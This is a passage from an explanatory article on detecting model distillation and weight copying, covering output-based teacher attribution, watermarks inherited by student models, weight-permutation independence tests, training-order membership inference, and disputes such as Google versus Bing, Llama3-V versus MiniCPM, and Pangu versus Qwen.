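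When the inspector has not calibrated on the teacher, the test detects 13 of 19 students and makes 5 false matches in 19. The likelihood ratio is (13/19)/(5/19), or 2.6. By the odds rule, a positive result raises a 20% suspicion to about 39%, so an accusation would still probably be wrong. Calibrating on the right teacher removed all the false matches, but 19 trials are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 15%. At that rate, the ratio would be about 4.6, and a positive result would raise the suspicion from 20% to 53%.

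Even these figures don't quite measure the risk to an innocent developer. All 19 students had a teacher, so each false match was to the wrong teacher. Rawat and colleagues didn't test any models without a teacher in these trials, and the false-match rate for those models could be higher or lower.

The seven released models gave better results. Rawat and colleagues tested each one after calibrating on the other six. They detected six of the seven and made no false matches when they removed R1 from the list. They missed s1.1-32B because its margin on one question set was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176. But when they used the threshold of 0.067 from their own students, they judged only 15 of 28 trials on these models correctly. Good detection seems to require calibrating on known students of the same teacher. The owner of a suspected teacher could make such students by distilling its own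 model into several open-weight ones.

Identifying a teacher is easier than detecting distillation because the inspector compares scores from the same two models on the same questions, so anything that affects every candidate equally cancels out. Detecting distillation requires comparing a margin with margins from other models, and their size varies with the teacher. In some of the identification results, the real teacher beat three other candidates on all 200 questions, which has a probability under chance of (1/4)²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. This rules out a random ranking but isn't equally strong evidence of distillation, because a model built without a teacher would also resemble some candidates more than others.

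### Unusual characters from o1 and o3

Rawat and colleagues found another signal in the symbols that o1 and o3 use. These models often write symbols, such as the bullet "•", that are not among the 128 basic characters of ASCII. The researchers scored each o1 answer once as written and once with every such symbol replaced by a plain-text code. A model that has learned o1's habits should have gained more on the original version.

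The gap between the two scores was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students that the researchers trained on o1's answers and summarised traces. It was −0.073 to 0.037 for nine Google and Meta models, used as controls, that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3. Three of the controls had a statistically significant positive gap, so a test of significance alone would have flagged them. Every student had a larger gap than every control, but the researchers used only 100 questions and treat the signal as a cue rather than standalone evidence. A builder could also remove the signal by replacing the symbols before training.

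Other teachers' answers have more obvious patterns. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered step headings in all 200 answers checked, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. This may be why simple word overlap identified all of Llama's students and none of GPT-OSS-120B's. The special answer format mentioned above suppresses Llama's headings.

### Sentence structure

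An inspector who can't see a model's token probabilities has only its text to examine. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) distilled five open models into GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on seven datasets of summaries, questions and instructions. Measuring the similarity between student and teacher texts identified the teacher barely better than chance, as did checking which teacher assigned the student's text the highest probability. In one case, Gemma assigned its own student's summaries a much lower probability than other models did.

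Patterns of grammar worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house" becomes determiner, adjective, noun. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns and trained a simple classifier to identify the teacher from them. It was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Using ordinary word sequences instead gave 44% to 68% accuracy and was slightly better on one dataset. Wadhwa and colleagues say the practical value of this accuracy is unclear. Their classifier also has to choose one of the five teachers.

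Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed the idea into a method that can decline to name anyone. They count patterns of three to five parts of speech, average them into a profile for each candidate, and drop the 15% of patterns that differ least between candidates. They then measure whether the subject model is closer to a profile than would be expected:

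$$Z_k=\frac{1}{N\sigma_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\delta_{i,k}-\mu_{i,k}\right)$$

Here $\delta_{i,k}$ is the distance from the subject model's answer on question $i$ to candidate $k$'s profile, $\mu_{i,k}$ is the average distance from the other candidates' answers to that profile, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest $Z_k$ is the most likely teacher, but the inspector names nobody if the runner-up's score is too close. The other candidates substitute for the independent models that an inspector usually lacks, though imperfectly, because there are few of them and they may have learned from one another.

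A text classifier can also lose accuracy as the teacher changes. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted a separate version of a language model to the writing of each of five model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and attributed each text to the family whose version predicted it best. Accuracy was 99.7% on familiar subjects and model versions, 84.3% on newer versions, and 74.3% when the subjects were also new. They report that the method identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tried. An inspector would still need to consider which version of the teacher the builder had used.

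### Expert routing

Some language models divide parts of their network into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Leave It to the Experts* tests whether a student picks up its teacher's way of dividing work among the experts. It records which experts handle each subject and which ones tend to work together. Because expert numbers are arbitrary, it renumbers the experts to make the two models as alike as possible before comparing them.

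The researchers could see only the text output of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so they trained a smaller open model on its answers to 280 prompts and examined the routing of this stand-in. For each of nine datasets, they trained one student with R1's answers and one without, then chose the student whose routing was closer to the stand-in's. Using the students' own routing, they chose correctly in 8 of 9 pairs, which the paper reports as 94% by averaging over four subject areas of unequal size. When they replaced the students with stand-ins as well, they chose correctly in all 9 pairs, which guessing would achieve on average once in 512 tries.

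The test covered only nine pairs, and a classifier that looked at writing style alone got 7 of them right. The stand-ins had learned from text, so any signal in their routing must already have been in the text. The bigger limitation is that the test starts with two models, exactly one of which is a student, while an inspector has a single model that may or may not be one.

### With the student's weights

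Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the inspector has the student's weights and can query the teacher. They tested only image models. Their method trains a generator to produce images that the student classifies confidently and that match the averages its layers stored during training. It then gives these images to every candidate teacher and picks the one whose outputs are most like the student's.

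With 100 generated images, this method identified the right teacher out of four candidates for 87% to 89% of students on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, a larger set, it identified the right teacher out of three candidates for 75% to 79% of students. For ten public models that generate images from text, Shi and colleagues left the prompt empty and compared the resulting images. With 50 or more images, they identified every teacher.

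They also asked the yes-or-no question for the image-generating models, pairing each with its real teacher and two others. Accuracy was 86% with 50 images and 80% with 100. Always answering "no" would have scored 67%. As with language models, choosing among candidates was easier than judging one alone.

Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the student's training came from the teacher rather than from correct labels. When the teacher's share of the loss was below half, the student could be as far from its teacher as from an unrelated model of the same design, and the method failed. A negative result therefore can't rule out a teacher that contributed only part of the training.

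### Finding the questions

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, look for the questions used in distillation rather than the teacher. They found that a student answers a question it has trained on with more certainty, so that more of its tokens have a probability close to 1. Their score for a question $q$ is

$$S(q)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(1-p_i\right)^{0.6}$$

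where $p_i$ is the probability the student gave to the $i$-th token of its own answer, and $E$ is the number of tokens with a probability below 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.06 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.66. A low score suggests that the student has seen the question.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four fifths of the s1 examples and kept the rest for comparison. A seen question scored lower than an unseen one 91.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions, the test found 47% of the seen ones. The 91.8% figure fell to 72.8% on the LIMO dataset and 64.9% on S1.1, whose answers come from DeepSeek-R1. Standard membership tests on the question text stayed near 50%.

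A provider might run such a test on the questions that suspicious accounts had sent it. Zhang, Choi and colleagues did not try this. A match would not identify the teacher, because the student could have learned the same question from a public dataset with another model's answer.

### After further training

Most builders keep training a model after distilling it, often by reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Of these studies, only the one by Jang and colleagues tests whether the teacher can still be identified after this further training. They examined twelve public models that other groups had developed from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten were trained further with rewards or self-play and no new R1 answers, and the other two were trained on more R1 answers.

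The syntax method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models, on two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of ordinary conversation. It did not identify R1 as the teacher of either of the two Qwen models from before distillation. This check matters because a method that simply favoured R1 would also have got all twelve right. However, the twelve models descend from only two students of one teacher.

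Jang and colleagues tested Rawat and colleagues' method on the same models. With the original Qwen models as references, it named R1 as the teacher for all twelve on mathematics, but for none on one conversation set and only four on the other. Later training probably wasn't the main cause of these failures, because the method also failed on both of DeepSeek's own students with the first conversation set and on one with the second. With the already distilled students as references, it got only 3 of 12 right even on mathematics. An inspector who doesn't know the history of an earlier version could easily make the mistake of using an already distilled model as the reference.

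Students that learned from several teachers remain a problem for all of these methods. Rawat and colleagues tried one programming model that had learned from R1 and other models, and saw a signal from its teachers, but they left it out of their accuracy figures. None of the studies tests a student trained on one model's answers after another model has rewritten them. Zhang, Choi and colleagues reworded the questions, not the answers. The studies also don't test a teacher that only grades the student's attempts, which may leave no trace of its wording.

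## Experiments with marks planted in a teacher's outputs

In December 2010 Google planted false search results to find out whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying from it. According to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* (2011), Google first became suspicious because of misspelled searches. When someone searched Google for "torsoraphy", Google corrected the word to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed its Wikipedia page first. Bing did not correct the spelling but still listed the same page first. Google also saw the two engines' top ten results grow more alike that October, but this was weak evidence of copying, because two good search engines should often return similar results.

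Google then invented about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each one. Before that, Google and Bing had returned either nothing or a few poor matches for these queries. From 17 December, about 20 Google engineers ran the queries at home in Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar on, and clicked the planted results. Two weeks later, some of the planted pages appeared on Bing for the same queries. Google counted seven to nine matches out of 100, depending on when it checked.

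Microsoft replied twice. Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011) said that its ranking used more than 1,000 signals, that click data from users who had agreed to share it was a small part of these, and that Google had engineered "extreme outliers". A day later, Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011) said "We do not copy results from any of our competitors" and called the test a form of click fraud. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts answered that Google had used rare queries because they were the easiest to test, and that the matches proved that clicks on Google fed into Bing's rankings. He conceded that only Microsoft knew how much those clicks counted.

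The two companies were partly answering different questions. Information passed from Google to Bing through users' browsers. But Bing had almost no other information about an invented word, so the matches can't show how much Google contributed to Bing's results for ordinary searches.

### Why the mark should be random

Cutts compared the planted results to a mapmaker's fake street, as eWeek's *Microsoft, Google Execs Tussle over Bing Accusations* reports. An owner who picks the mark at random, like the nine-digit numbers in the news publisher example, can also calculate the false positive rate. Suppose Google had drawn the page for each query at random from a list of 1,000. If no information about the draw reached Bing, the chance of a match on any one query would be at most 1 in 1,000, and the chance of seven or more matches would be

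$$P(\text{at least 7 of 100})\le\binom{100}{7}\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{7}\approx 1.6\times10^{-11}$$

or less than one in 60 billion. This holds however Bing works, because the randomness is in Google's draw.

The calculation can give evidence of copying, but a missing mark doesn't show that nothing was copied. More than 90 of the planted results never appeared on Bing, although the engineers had clicked on those too.

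### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model chooses a token at every step, so its owner can plant thousands of small marks in its answers. In a common scheme, the software that runs the teacher uses the last two tokens and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which picks a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured tokens for the next position. The software adds a fixed bonus to the teacher's score for each favoured token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token as usual. It then repeats this with the two newest tokens, which produce a different favoured list.

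A bonus of 3 multiplies the weight of each favoured token by $e^3$, or about 20, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the favoured tokens together had 25% of the probability without the bonus, they have 87% with it. The bonus seldom changes a word that the teacher was almost certain to write, so the mark is weak in text where the teacher has little choice of words.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the favoured tokens. To test a student, the owner prompts it and counts the favoured tokens in its answers. If the student has learned nothing from marked text, its choices are unrelated to the key, and each scored token has a 25% chance of being favoured. For $N$ distinct scored tokens, of which $G$ are favoured, with an expected share of $\gamma$,

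$$z=\frac{G-\gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In 1,000 tokens, a model that had never learned from marked text would produce about 250 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the count is 310, $z$ is 60/13.7, or about 4.4. Such a model would score that high about once in 100,000 tests.

The tokens have to be distinct because the same three tokens in a row always give the same result, so a student that repeats one phrase 50 times provides only one piece of evidence. The prompts can also cause false alarms, because owners often test with marked text and a student that repeats a phrase from the prompt also repeats its mark.

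Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, measured how much scoring phrases from the prompt distorts the test. For models that had never trained on marked text, p-values (the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had no marked training data) should average about 0.5. When they removed repeats but still scored phrases from the prompt, the average was below 10⁻³⁰. When they also excluded those phrases, it was 0.42.

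### What students inherit

In that study, Sander and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that students inherit watermarks. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and used them to train Llama-1-7B, an older model that had learned from different data. They varied the share of watermarked text from none to all. They call watermarked text "radioactive", a term from earlier work on images, because it contaminates the models that train on it.

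The strength of the evidence depended on what the owner of the teacher could examine. The table shows the approximate share of marked text in the student's fine-tuning data at which the p-value fell below 1 in 100,000:

| The owner can see | Owner kept the text the student trained on | Owner has only similar text |
|---|---|---|
| The student's token probabilities | 1% | 5% |
| Only the student's answers | 1% | 10% |

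The smallest nonzero share tested was one percent. Even at that share, a test using the original text and the student's token probabilities gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

Having the right text helps because the student learns which words tend to follow certain pairs of words, but not the key. The favoured list for one pair gives no information about the list for another, so the owner has to test the student on word pairs that it probably saw in training. When Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English text, the evidence was overwhelming in English but much weaker in four other languages, where p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008. The inherited mark was far stronger when each list depended on one previous token instead of two, and it nearly disappeared when each list depended on four.

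Training on marked text did not noticeably harm the student. Its average score on four tests was 15.8 when none of the training text was marked and 15.7 when all of it was. Later training can weaken an inherited mark, but it did not erase the mark in the case Sander and colleagues tested.

These percentages refer to the fine-tuning data, a small final part of a model's training. A developer that mixes a teacher's answers into a much larger collection of text might leave a weaker mark, and this experiment doesn't show how much weaker.

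### Marks designed to survive distillation

An ordinary watermark gives every favoured token the same bonus, including tokens that make no sense in the sentence. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead choose the bonus according to what a student is likely to learn. They don't know which model the student will be, so they use a small model of their own, called the proxy, in its place. The adjustment to the teacher's score for token $t$ is proportional to

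$$\Delta_t=q_t\left(\mathbb{I}[t\in S]-L\right),\qquad L=\sum_{i\in S}q_i$$

Here $S$ is the favoured list, $q_t$ is the probability that the proxy gives to token $t$, and $L$ is the total probability that it gives to the favoured tokens. The term $\mathbb{I}[t\in S]$ is 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other. The formula gives the rate at which $L$ would rise as the proxy's score for $t$ increased. They derived it by asking which tokens, used as training data, would most increase the proxy's tendency to write favoured tokens. They use this approximation because the exact answer takes too much computing to work out for every token.

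Suppose $L$ is 0.4. If the proxy gives a favoured token a probability of 0.3, the token's adjustment is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. A favoured token with a probability of 0.001 gets an adjustment of only 0.0006, so the mark hardly ever puts an absurd word in the text. An unfavoured token with a probability of 0.5 gets an adjustment of −0.2.

To test a student, Xu and colleagues measure the average probability $g$ that it gives to favoured tokens in $n$ contexts, each ending in a different pair of tokens. Their p-value is

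$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

which never understates the chance of a false alarm. They favour half the vocabulary, so $\gamma$ is 0.5. If a student gave favoured tokens an average probability of 0.52 over 10,000 contexts, $p$ would be $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003.

They compared the new mark with the ordinary one by distilling a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into 3-billion-parameter students. On school-level mathematics problems, with both marks set to strengths that left the teacher equally accurate, the new mark gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary one 0.09. The new mark also did better for dialogue and programming, and with a Llama student and a Qwen proxy.

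A p-value of 0.01 is modest evidence, since an owner who tested 100 innocent models could expect one to score that low by chance. It is also much weaker than the results Sander and colleagues obtained, but the two experiments aren't comparable. The mathematics student models made one pass through solutions to 7,473 problems, while the Llama student models made three passes through 100,000 examples. Solutions to arithmetic problems probably also allow less choice of words.

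Owners can mark test questions as well as answers. Xu and colleagues describe 2025 work, also by Sander and others, that planted watermarked samples in public benchmarks to reveal which models had trained on them.

*How To Catch a Distilled Model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting the mark in the teacher's weights. The researchers selected neurons that were active in between 1% and 50% of contexts in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They assigned each neuron 256 random tokens and used a secret key to choose which tokens should become more probable when the neuron was active and which less probable. They then trained the teacher to behave this way while keeping its other outputs close to the original. To test a suspect model, they compare the probabilities it gives these tokens in passages that activate a neuron and in passages that do not. They score the suspect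 with the true key and with 1,000 random keys to measure how well a key fits by chance.

A student with 1.5 billion parameters that trained on the teacher's full probabilities passed the test clearly. The student that trained only on the teacher's text missed the researchers' threshold, with a p-value of 0.012, or 0.035 after they subtracted the unmarked teacher's behaviour. The researchers consider this result promising, but builders who distil somebody else's model usually have only its text, so the weaker result is the relevant one. The experiment used one teacher and one size of student, both from the Qwen family.

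### A preference passed through numbers

A student can also pick up a trait that its teacher's text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, train a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and one Qwen model.

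One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of unrelated ones. A teacher that was more likely to mention cats would then choose slightly different numbers, and a student that learned to choose those numbers would also become more likely to mention cats.

This explanation depends on teacher and student having the same entanglements, and in the experiments by Nief and colleagues both started as the same model. A model from another family learned its associations separately, so the same numbers would presumably not push it towards cats. If so, finding the trait would suggest that the student learned from the marked teacher and started from the same model, but not finding it would not be evidence against distillation between families. Ordinary watermarks don't have this limitation, because the mark is in the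 order of the words and any model that learns the text can learn it.

Even with the same starting model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size. They didn't find it in Llama 3.1 at all.

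How often the trait appeared also depended on the instructions that preceded each conversation. In one case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening line telling the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same opening line, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions about animals. The rate was 0.9% with Qwen's usual opening line and 13% with none, compared with the model's original rate of 8.9%. An inspector who didn't know which opening line the builder had used could easily miss the trait.

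### What a mark costs and whom it identifies

A mark can only reveal copying that happens after the owner starts using it. If a builder collected the teacher's answers last year, a mark introduced today won't reveal that.

Marking can also make the teacher worse. In a test with partly marked training data, Xu and colleagues set the marks to strengths at which the teacher solved 52% of the mathematics problems with their mark and 47% with the ordinary one. They assume that a provider would mark only the answers to accounts it suspected, to avoid lowering quality for all its customers. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and both methods gave weak evidence when the marked share was small.

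Marking every answer causes another problem, because users post a chatbot's answers online, where other developers may collect the marked text and train on it. Suppose a test detects 90% of students and wrongly flags one in 100,000 models that never trained on marked text. By the odds rule, a positive result would raise the probability that a model had trained on such text from 2% to 99.9%. But if one in 20 independent developers has collected enough marked text from the web to trigger the test, the likelihood ratio for distillation is 0.9/0.05, or 18, and the same result raises the probability of distillation from 2% to only 27%. Sander and colleagues caution that their test may not show that anyone used the teacher directly.

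Giving each customer a different key would connect the text to an account, though the account holder might have sold or published the text. The owner would also have to test the student against every key. With 100,000 customers, a result that happens by chance once in 100,000 tests should turn up about once even if the student wasn't trained on any of the marked text.

An owner who invents keys after seeing the student can keep trying until one fits, so the calculated false positive rate applies only if the owner fixed the key before the student existed. An outside inspector would need proof of that, such as a copy of the key deposited with a third party.

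## Testing whether a model's weights came from another model

An owner who planted no mark can still find out whether somebody copied its weights, because every training run begins by filling the model's weight matrices with random numbers, which training then changes in small steps. Two developers who train separately from scratch start and finish with different numbers, even if they use the same data and code. A developer who trains a finished model further starts with that model's numbers and usually leaves most of them close to where they were.

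A common measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two lists of weights in the same order. Their similarity is 1 if the lists are identical. For two independent lists of $n$ random numbers centred on zero, the similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.001 for a matrix of a million weights. A similarity of 0.05 would then be 50 standard deviations from zero.

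No such calculation exists for a writing style, so tests for distillation need many comparison models. But trained weights aren't purely random either. Similar data might push independent models towards similar values, and a sound test has to allow for that.

### A p-value from shuffled units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether one model's weights came from another without retraining any models. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

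Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a number from the layer's input and passes it on. Swapping two units, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights were equally likely in either order, and the usual training methods treat every unit alike, so training was just as likely to produce the swapped model as the real one.

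The inspector can therefore shuffle one model's units many times and measure its similarity to the other model each time. If the models are independent, the real order is only one more shuffle and could rank anywhere among them. With $T$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+K}{T+1}$$

where $K$ is the number of shuffles that match the other model at least as well as the real order does. If the real order beats all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. The shuffled copies replace the repeated training runs that an inspector could never afford.

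A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In a copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Between independent models the pairing is random, and a random pairing of ten units matches all ten by number once in 3.6 million tries. Zhu and colleagues convert the agreement in each layer into a p-value and then combine the p-values.

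They tried this on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama-7B. Six were trained separately, and the rest were fine-tuned from those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had negligible p-values, often too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. For the four unrelated models they list beside Llama 2, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.98.

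To check whether shared training data could cause a false alarm, researchers trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Running four versions of the test at four points in training gave 16 p-values between 0.027 and 0.93. Only one was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. The runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, far short of a full training run, but the mathematical argument for the test doesn't depend on the length of training.

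Comparing outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its token probabilities than two independently trained models did.

The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B with a negligible p-value. Llama 3.1 70B, an independent model of the same size, had a p-value of 0.57 in the same comparison.

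A positive result doesn't show which model came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Open-weight models often legitimately share an ancestor.

### Disguised copies

Someone who copies a model can defeat the simple test by shuffling its hidden units. The copy still gives the same answers, but its unit 1 no longer corresponds to unit 1 in the original.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this. In Llama and many similar models, each hidden unit computes two numbers, called the gate and up projections, and multiplies them. A copier who moves a unit has to move both parts. The inspector pairs the units of the two models by their gate values, then separately by their up values, and checks whether the two pairings match, as they should if one model is a shuffled copy of the other.

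The p-values from this version aren't proven to be valid, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. The test still distinguished all the related pairs from the unrelated ones. The researchers then attacked a Llama 2 descendant, replacing the hidden units in one layer at a time with a block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still detected the relationship in each of the 32 layers. It also works when the models differ in size. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept.

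### The order of the training data

These tests need both sets of weights, but if the suspect runs a model behind a chat service, the owner can only send it text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use another random choice that developers make anyway, the order of the training data. A model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to texts it trained on recently than to earlier ones. If the suspect's model came from the owner's, it should also give slightly higher probabilities to the texts that the owner's model trained on later.

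The owner measures this with

$$\phi=\rho\left(\left\{\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)}\right\}_{i=1}^{n},\ \{t_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a training text, $t_i$ is its place in the training order, $\mu$ is the suspect model's probability for it, and $\mu_0$ is the probability from an unrelated reference model. The symbol $\rho$ stands for rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists rise together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The reference model does the same job as in Rawat and colleagues' method, and it cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

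If the owner shuffled the data at random, a model unconnected to that training run can correlate with the order only by chance. This is true even if its builder used exactly the same texts, so the shared web data that complicates distillation tests isn't a problem here.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs a lot of texts. The test statistic is roughly $\rho\sqrt{n}$ for a correlation $\rho$ measured over $n$ texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives a value of 1 with 10,000 texts, which could easily occur by chance. With a million texts it gives 10, which would occur by chance about once in 10²³ tries.

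Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 12 models that other developers had made from OLMo, an open model with published training data, and 29 made from Pythia, a family of research models. They used 5 million tokens of queries for each OLMo model and 100,000 for each Pythia model. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of the 41 models. Four of the six were the smallest Pythia models, and three of those had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the originals. A copier could therefore escape detection by degrading the model, but only by damaging it badly.

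Extensive further training weakens the signal without removing it. With 64 million tokens of queries, the test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for an OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens. For a later version, after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training, it gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million tokens of queries.

The method also revealed an apparent error in the public documentation for the model pythia-2.8b-deduped. The model is listed as trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its probabilities correlated with the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

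The owner can test a suspect model without its token probabilities, because rough estimates of them from its answers also gave low p-values. Testing is much harder when the owner has only text that somebody posted. One method counts the phrases the text shares with each part of the training data, and it took more than a million tokens to bring the median p-value below 0.05. Another method retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data and checks which version best predicts the text. It gave a median p-value of about 0.001 from 640 tokens generated by a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. But in small-scale experiments it failed once the copier had fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

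All of these tests require the ordered training data, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a less sensitive part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outside inspector would also need proof that the order is genuine, because a dishonest owner could sort the texts by the suspect model's probabilities and present the result as its training order.

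### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Public disputes have mostly relied on cruder measurements. In May 2024, two Stanford students and a University of Southern California graduate announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face published a post titled *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, accusing them of copying a MiniCPM model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. The user pointed to code that was identical except for renamed variables, and to an identical tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had invented.

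The MiniCPM team found that Llama3-V ran correctly in MiniCPM's code after they renamed its parameters. This showed that the two models had the same design, but it couldn't show that they had the same weights, because any model with the same layout would run.

The evidence about the weights came from how the models read ancient Chinese characters. The team had trained MiniCPM to read characters from bamboo slips of the Warring States period, using scans that it had labelled itself. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the team had never made these scans public. On about 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time. Every other pair of models that the team compared agreed on none.

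Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 images that both misread. If the test had exactly 1,000 images, both models read 752 correctly, so their 87% match means they also gave the same wrong answer about 118 times. Unrelated models often choose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test, but Llama3-V and MiniCPM had to name characters that hardly anyone can read.

An ordinary lineage test might have been less useful, because both models were built on Meta's Llama 3. Comparing all their weights would presumably have shown a close relationship even if the students had done everything else themselves, so the inspector would have had to compare only the parts that MiniCPM added. The team found that a copy of MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights scored almost the same as Llama3-V, and wondered whether Llama3-V was such a copy.

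One of Llama3-V's developers had said the tokenizer came from an earlier MiniCPM release, but the accuser showed that the earlier file was different. The two Stanford students then apologised and admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's (South China Morning Post, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*). They admitted less than the bamboo test suggests. China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes one of the developers as saying they had taken down all references to the model.

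### Pangu Pro and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. The model has 72 billion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few experts. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the group argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had copied Qwen's weights into Pangu Pro's experts and then continued training.

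In each layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices in the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

Yoon and colleagues also measured other models. Most pairs among twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so zero would have been the wrong baseline. Within the Qwen family, the range was 0.4 to 0.9. If some of those Qwen models started from separate random weights, a shared training recipe can produce correlations nearly as high as Pangu's 0.927. Huawei might then have got a high score by following a recipe similar to Alibaba's, though a score that high would still be unusual for two companies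 working separately.

They also examined known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from another of its models. The curves stayed very similar. This shows that the method can recognise a copy, but it is little evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag an independent model.

Shuffling can't supply the missing false positive rate either. Changing the order of a matrix's weights doesn't change their standard deviation, so every shuffled copy of Pangu would have exactly the same curves as the original. This helps detect a copier who rearranges the units, but it also means that shuffling doesn't produce the random variation that Zhu and colleagues use to calculate a p-value.

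Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). HonestAGI had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. A copyright notice is good evidence of borrowed code, but a developer can borrow code and still train its own weights.

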